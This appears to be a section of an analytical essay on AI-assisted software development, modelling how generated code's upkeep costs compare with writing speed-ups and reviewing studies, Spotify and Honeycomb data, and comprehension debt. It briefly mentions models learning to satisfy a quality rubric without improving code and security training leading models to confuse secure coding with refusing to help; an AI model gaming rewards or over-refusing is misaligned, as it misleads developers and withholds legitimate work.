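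The reward for that practice has to include function. Let *f* be 1 if a program works and *s* be 1 if it withstands the attacks, with 0 for failure in each case. If the reward is *f* + *s*, a program that does nothing can earn 1 point for being secure, the same as a working program with a vulnerability. Multiplying them avoids this:

$$R = f \times s$$

Now only a program that is both working and secure gets a point. But the model may earn that point too rarely to learn from it. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, models avoided the kind of flaw in the LocalAI task in only 2.4% of attempts. If a model makes eight attempts at that rate, there is an 82% chance that all eight get zero, in which case it learns nothing from the task with GRPO. Developers could give the model hints at first, or start with flaws that it sometimes avoids.

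Patir and colleagues warn that security training can make generated code less functional, that it works unevenly across models and weaknesses, and that reinforcement learning can lead a model to confuse secure coding with refusing to help. SVEN, for example, caused a small drop in functional performance on HumanEval. Using scanner results as the reward would probably add the problem seen with PromSec, where those results improved but most programs didn't run correctly.

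Rewards for code quality, such as Cursor's, have a similar weakness, because a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without making the code easier to change. A prompt can make code tidier without any training, as one listing bad habits did in SlopCodeBench.

### What Spotify changed

Spotify's engineers now merge more than twice as many changes a month as before, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Singer, who heads technology and platforms at the company, says the pace of change has strained its systems, but doesn't attribute this to poor AI-written code.

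Two of the problems in Singer's account had little to do with generated code. On 24 June 2026, podcast videos that normally appear within minutes took hours. A scheduled batch job was competing for computing power, each video needed more processing than before, and a bug had cut throughput by about 10%. Some processing failures could also go unnoticed for hours because they triggered no alert. Spotify added monitoring of the whole process, gave new uploads priority and bought more capacity. The second problem was that high demand for AI had made spare computing power scarce across the industry, so users noticed when Spotify had to move traffic away from a failed region. After an incident in May, the company doubled its reserved capacity at the edge of its network.

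A third problem is that merge gates can miss harmful changes. An automated upgrade of a software component passed all of Spotify's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Spotify is strengthening the checks, expanding its capacity to undo changes, and scheduling automated changes for hours when the responsible team is at work. The last two measures shorten the time a bad change does harm once it gets past the checks, which is useful because no test suite can catch everything.

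Singer doesn't give failure rates from before and after the new controls, so we can't tell how well they work. Honeycomb, a smaller company that sells monitoring tools, offers a rough comparison in *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. Its merged changes rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. Incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 and then 53 in the first two quarters of 2026, an average of 2.3 times as many. Incidents per change therefore stayed about the same. Honeycomb says it has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits safeguards such as limited permissions for agents and switches that turn off a new feature without another release.

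Singer says individual releases of Spotify's mobile app can look healthy while small regressions accumulate or affect only particular phones. If each release made the app start 1% more slowly and the release check allowed up to 2%, every release would pass, but after 30 of them the app would take about 35% longer to start. To catch the slowdown, a team has to compare new releases with one from months ago as well as with the previous one.

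## When upkeep cancels the time saved in writing

The fourth premise is that upkeep eventually uses up the hours saved in writing. Whether it does depends mostly on how much upkeep an AI-written feature needs compared with one written by hand, which nobody has measured well. In the simple model below, a team whose AI tools double its writing speed but add 50% to the upkeep of each feature is ahead for about four years and behind after that. If the tools don't add to upkeep, the team never falls behind.

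### A model of writing and upkeep

Suppose a team has *H* working hours a month, a feature takes *w* hours to write, and each finished feature then needs *m* hours of upkeep every month. With *N* features, upkeep takes *mN* hours and leaves *H* − *mN* for writing, so the number of features grows at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{H - mN}{w}$$

For a team that starts with no code, the solution is

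$$N(t) = \frac{H}{m}\left(1 - e^{-mt/w}\right)$$

Growth slows as upkeep fills more of each month. The ceiling is *H*/*m* features, at which point upkeep takes all the team's time.

Now suppose AI makes writing *s* times faster and upkeep *k* times dearer per feature. Replacing *w* by *w*/*s* and *m* by *km* gives

$$N_{\text{AI}}(t) = \frac{H}{km}\left(1 - e^{-kmst/w}\right)$$

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. The team has 1,000 hours a month, and without AI a feature takes 100 hours to write and 2 hours a month to keep. With AI, writing is twice as fast (*s* = 2), and the table shows three possible values of *k*:

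| Months | Without AI | AI, *k* = 1.5 | AI, *k* = 1 | AI, *k* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 107 | 171 | 191 | 202 |
| 24 | 191 | 254 | 309 | 342 |
| 36 | 257 | 295 | 382 | 440 |
| 60 | 349 | 324 | 455 | 556 |
| 120 | 455 | 333 | 496 | 648 |
| Ceiling | 500 | 333 | 500 | 667 |

With *k* = 1.5, the AI team has 60% more features after a year, but the other team overtakes it at about 50 months, when both have 317. With *k* = 1, the two teams have the same ceiling and the other team never catches up, because the AI team reaches any given number of features in half the time (it has 191 after 12 months, the other team after 24). With *k* below 1, the AI team's ceiling is higher and its lead is permanent.

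Writing speed matters little in the long run. With *k* = 1.5 and a speed-up of 1.2, the other team overtakes the AI team after about 26 months. If writing took no time at all, the AI team would reach its ceiling of 333 features at once, and the other team would still overtake it after 55 months.

The model assumes that the team never retires a feature, that *s* and *k* stay fixed, that all features are alike, and that nobody puts off upkeep to write something new. It also counts only hours, not the cost of the AI tools.

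How much extra upkeep a team can afford depends on how long it keeps the product. With *s* = 2, these are the values of *k* at which both teams would have the same number of features at the end:

| Life of the product | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 |
| 3 years | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 1.1 |

### Shore's rule that upkeep must halve

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore, a consultant who has also run an engineering department, argues for a much stricter rule. Under this rule, a team writing code twice as fast needs code that costs half as much to maintain, and a team writing three times as fast needs code that costs a third as much. In the model's terms, *k* must be 1/*s*.

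Shore assumes that each month of coding creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. He calculates that a team without AI spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months, compared with 35 months in the model above. He introduces AI in month 36. If AI doubles both output and the maintenance needed per unit of code, productivity takes five months to fall back to its level just before AI. If AI doubles only output, this takes 19 months, and productivity later drops below what it would have been without AI. Shore labels that point as 40 months, but on his graph it is at month 86, 50 months after AI is introduced.

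This seems to contradict the finding that *k* = 1 never leaves a team behind, but Shore is counting something else. He tracks how much new work a team produces each month, while the table counts all the features it has. In the model, the AI team's monthly output falls below the other team's after

$$t = \frac{w}{m} \cdot \frac{\ln s}{ks - 1}$$

months, or about 35 months with *s* = 2 and *k* = 1. Only if *k* is 1/*s* or less does this never happen, so Shore's rule is correct for monthly output. But at 35 months the AI team has 375 features and the other team has 250. It writes less because it has more to look after, which most customers would not consider a loss.

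Adding extra features would be a loss if they weren't worth having. Shore is right that extra code has to be maintained even if it is no worse than the old code, and a team that measures success by output will tend to forget this.

His point about lock-in is also good. Suppose the AI team with *k* = 1.5 stops using AI tools after two years, and its features still need 3 hours of upkeep each. Upkeep takes 763 of its 1,000 hours, which leaves it time to write about 2.4 features a month by hand, compared with 6.2 for the team that never used AI.

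### Older code bases and the early dip

Anderson, Parker and Tan compare using AI-generated code to borrowing at a much higher interest rate in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025). They consider such code fairly safe for prototypes, which will need major revision anyway, and most dangerous when inexperienced developers add it to an old system. In that case, they write, it may be best not to use it at all.

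In the model, an old system could reduce the gain from AI and also make it disappear sooner. If a team already has 300 features, upkeep takes 600 of its 1,000 hours a month and leaves 400. If AI affects only new code, the same formula applies with 400 hours instead of 1,000. After a year, the team has written 68 new features instead of 43, a gain of about 26, compared with 64 for a team with no old system. With *k* = 1.5, the curves still cross at 50 months. But if the new code also becomes entangled with the old code and adds 10% to the upkeep of the existing features from the start, the team loses another 60 hours a month and the curves cross after about 34 months.

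Anderson and colleagues base their argument on interviews, press reports and an economic model. They report that, without routine debt management, the model shows a brief improvement that debt later outweighs. This result matches the shape of the *k* = 1.5 curve, but the essay doesn't include the numbers behind the result. Its examples of ruinous debt, such as the failure of Southwest Airlines' crew scheduling in 2022, show how much damage neglected software can do, but the essay doesn't attribute them to AI. One of its main reasons for expecting a high *k* is also dated. An engineer told the researchers that AI can't see what a code base is like, but coding agents now routinely search the repository before they edit it.

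DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts almost the opposite course, a loss followed by a gain, which DORA calls a J-curve. Productivity dips at first because people have to learn the tools, check generated code, and adapt their testing and approval processes to a larger volume of changes.

DORA's sample calculation is for a company with 500 technical staff who cost $176,000 each a year:

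| Item | First year |
|---|---|
| Tools, training and infrastructure | $5.1 million |
| 15% lower productivity for three months | $3.3 million |
| Total investment | $8.4 million |
| Value of staff time saved | $11 million |
| Revenue from six extra features | $1.0 million |
| Cost of extra downtime | −$0.3 million |
| Total return | $11.6 million |

The return on investment is 39%, and the company recovers its money in about eight months. DORA stresses that the inputs are assumptions for each company to replace with its own. One of them, $330 per person a year for licences and usage, now looks very low. An engineering leader quoted in Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* spends $6,000 to $8,000 per engineer every month. At $6,000 a month, 500 people would cost $36 million a year, about three times the total return. People who use AI that heavily probably save more than the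 12.5% of their time that DORA's $11 million implies, but they would have to save far more to cover the cost.

The calculation can't settle the argument about debt because it covers only one year. DORA says that running software costs far more than building it and that generating code without oversight can lead to long-term debt, but doesn't count later upkeep as a cost. In the model, AI looks best in the first year, and AI-written features would need four times the upkeep to cancel the gain by the end of that year. The early dip makes little difference. If the AI team worked at its old writing speed with 15% fewer hours for three months, it would have about 153 features after a year instead of 171, still well ahead of the other team's 107.

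### Comprehension debt

Upkeep can take longer even when nothing is wrong with the code. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) uses its title for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anybody understands. Suppose half of the 2 hours of monthly upkeep is spent working out what a feature does and half changing it. If nobody on the team knows the code and working it out takes twice as long, upkeep rises to 3 hours and *k* is 1.5.

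*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which reports practitioners' experiences, concludes that working code and passing tests don't guarantee that other people can maintain it. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a student who had accepted generated code struggled to understand even the simplest syntax when it needed changing. Professionals sometimes take the same risk knowingly. One developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described running the code first and moving on if it works.

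The best measurement so far is a small experiment by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model, without knowing that a test of understanding would follow. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves and were 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

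If "20% faster" means 20% less time, finding faults in generated code took 1.25 times as long. If half of all upkeep took that much longer, *k* would be about 1.1. This is only a rough guide because the tasks were single methods and the model, Qwen3-32B, was small and old. In a real company, people also spend much of their time on code that a colleague wrote, where they have no author's advantage to lose. If that code were generated instead, they would lose the chance to ask the colleague about it.

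Oertel and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with different results. In one, with 52 developers, those who learned a new library with AI did worse on a quiz afterwards. The other, with 21, found no major difference. How people use the tools seems to matter more than how often. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that someone can delegate heavily and still have little comprehension debt if they check, explain and maintain the results, but that a single critical component nobody understands can create a lot of it.

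*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) suggests that AI may reduce technical debt through automatic refactoring and testing while teams lose track of how their systems work and why they built them that way.

### Code that never pays interest

A company that deletes a feature stops paying for its upkeep. Suppose the team retires 2% of its features each month, so that they last 50 months on average, and removing them takes no time. The ceilings become

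$$\frac{H}{m + rw} \text{ without AI, and } \frac{H}{km + rw/s} \text{ with AI}$$

where *r* is the share retired each month. With *k* = 1.5, both come to 250 features. The AI team gets there sooner and never falls behind, because its cheaper replacements exactly make up for its dearer upkeep. If features last less than 50 months on average, the AI team stays permanently ahead.

There can also be good reasons to take on debt deliberately. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, consider a team testing a product idea that will probably fail. A careful version costs *C*ᵣ to build and a quick one *C*ₛ. If the idea succeeds, which has probability *p*, the quick version needs repairs costing *D*. If it fails, the team throws the code away and never makes the repairs. The quick version is better when

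$$C_r - C_s > \delta\left[pD + (1-p)\Delta\Pi\right]$$

Here δ discounts later costs, and ΔΠ is how much more the careful version's parts would be worth to the team's next project. Suppose the careful version takes 100 hours, the quick one 40 and the repairs 90, and the project has a 30% chance of success. Ignoring discounting and reuse, the quick version saves 60 hours now but adds an expected 27 hours of repairs later. If the careful version's parts would be worth 40 hours more after a failure, the expected loss rises to 55 hours, and the quick version is only just worthwhile.

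Faster code generation can weaken this case for cutting corners. If AI makes both versions three times faster to build, the quick one saves only 20 hours, less than the expected 27 hours of repairs, so a team might as well ask for the careful version. But if AI speeds up repairs as much as building, the expected repair time falls to 9 hours and the quick version again saves time overall.

The argument doesn't justify security flaws. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a shortcut "toxic" if it can do harm even when the product fails. The document importer's path flaw is an example, because an attacker can exploit it on the first day of a trial that the company abandons a month later. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on how often teams throw away the code they meant to discard.

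DORA makes a similar case for using AI to try out more ideas. It assumes that only about a third of shipped features increase revenue. It therefore recommends building several cheap versions and paying to maintain and secure only those that prove valuable, which works only if someone deletes the rest.

### Better models and upkeep by agents

The model treats *k* as fixed, but next year's tools could reduce the upkeep of code that already exists. Suppose the AI team with *k* = 1.5 has 254 features after two years, and a better tool can tidy each of them in 5 hours of staff time, halving its monthly upkeep from 3 hours to 1.5. The clean-up takes about 1,270 hours and saves 381 hours a month, so the team recovers the time spent in just over three months. Afterwards, it spends as much time on upkeep as the team without AI but has a third more features. Agents already do well at repetitive migrations,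 though their record on repairing security flaws is weaker.

AI can also lower *k* by speeding up maintenance, without improving the code. If generated features need 1.8 times as much work but agents halve the time people spend on it, *k* is 0.9. Shore mentions this possibility near the end of his essay. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, some developers already hand code they don't understand back to an agent and rely on regression tests to check the repair, an approach with an effectiveness rating of 53.9%.

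Code may need different qualities if agents do most of the upkeep. Short functions and familiar names help people, but in the experiments with agents extending their own code, measures of complexity predicted later failure poorly, while failing tests and hidden changes in behaviour did real damage. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, reports strong opinions but little evidence on whether people still need to be able to read the code. Anecdotally, he adds, agents use fewer tokens on well-built software, so people and agents may benefit from many of the same qualities. *Does code quality still matter* (2026) raises a practical objection to inventing a programming language only for models, since there would be no existing code in it for them to learn from.

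Debt can also stay hidden until the requirements change, however good the tools are. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a program for marking students' work whose scoring rules were copied into many places. The developer proposed putting them into one shared model, but the AI assistant advised against it as over-engineering. The copies did no harm until the program needed a second way of grading, and then every change had to be made in every copy. A measurement of *k* before that point would have come out low.

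### How well anyone has measured *k*

The study closest to measuring a shift in upkeep uses old data and measures something slightly different. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, setting those in languages the preview supported against those in other languages. Pull requests needed 2.4% more rework. The most active contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own, while less active contributors submitted more.

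This is decent evidence that AI can move work from newcomers to experts, but it covers rework before a merge, not upkeep afterwards. The figures are also of little use for judging today's agents.

Other results allow only rough estimates of *k*. Xia and Miller's ratios of 1.51 for bug fixes and 1.11 for all changes are per line, so the ratio per feature is higher if AI uses more lines for the same feature. The median times in Borg and colleagues' experiment give a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.2. At the low end of these ratios, upkeep never cancels the time AI saves, while at the high end it does so after about four years.

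A company could measure both quantities for itself, though *s* is much easier to measure. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), Shore recommends an experiment modelled on METR's first trial. Developers estimate each task before they know whether they will use AI, because people who expect to use it give lower estimates. If tasks typically take twice their estimates without AI and exactly their estimates with it, *s* is 2.

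Shore's preferred way to track upkeep is to measure the share of a team's time spent on new, valuable work. When he ran an engineering department, trends took three to six months to show, and it was a year before he was confident that an improvement would last. But this share falls as a product grows, even if the code gets no worse. In the model, upkeep takes 21% of the time after a year without AI and 38% with AI and *k* = 1, although each feature needs the same 2 hours of upkeep. To estimate *k*, a team would have to record upkeep hours separately for features written with and without AI, then divide each total by the number of features in that group.
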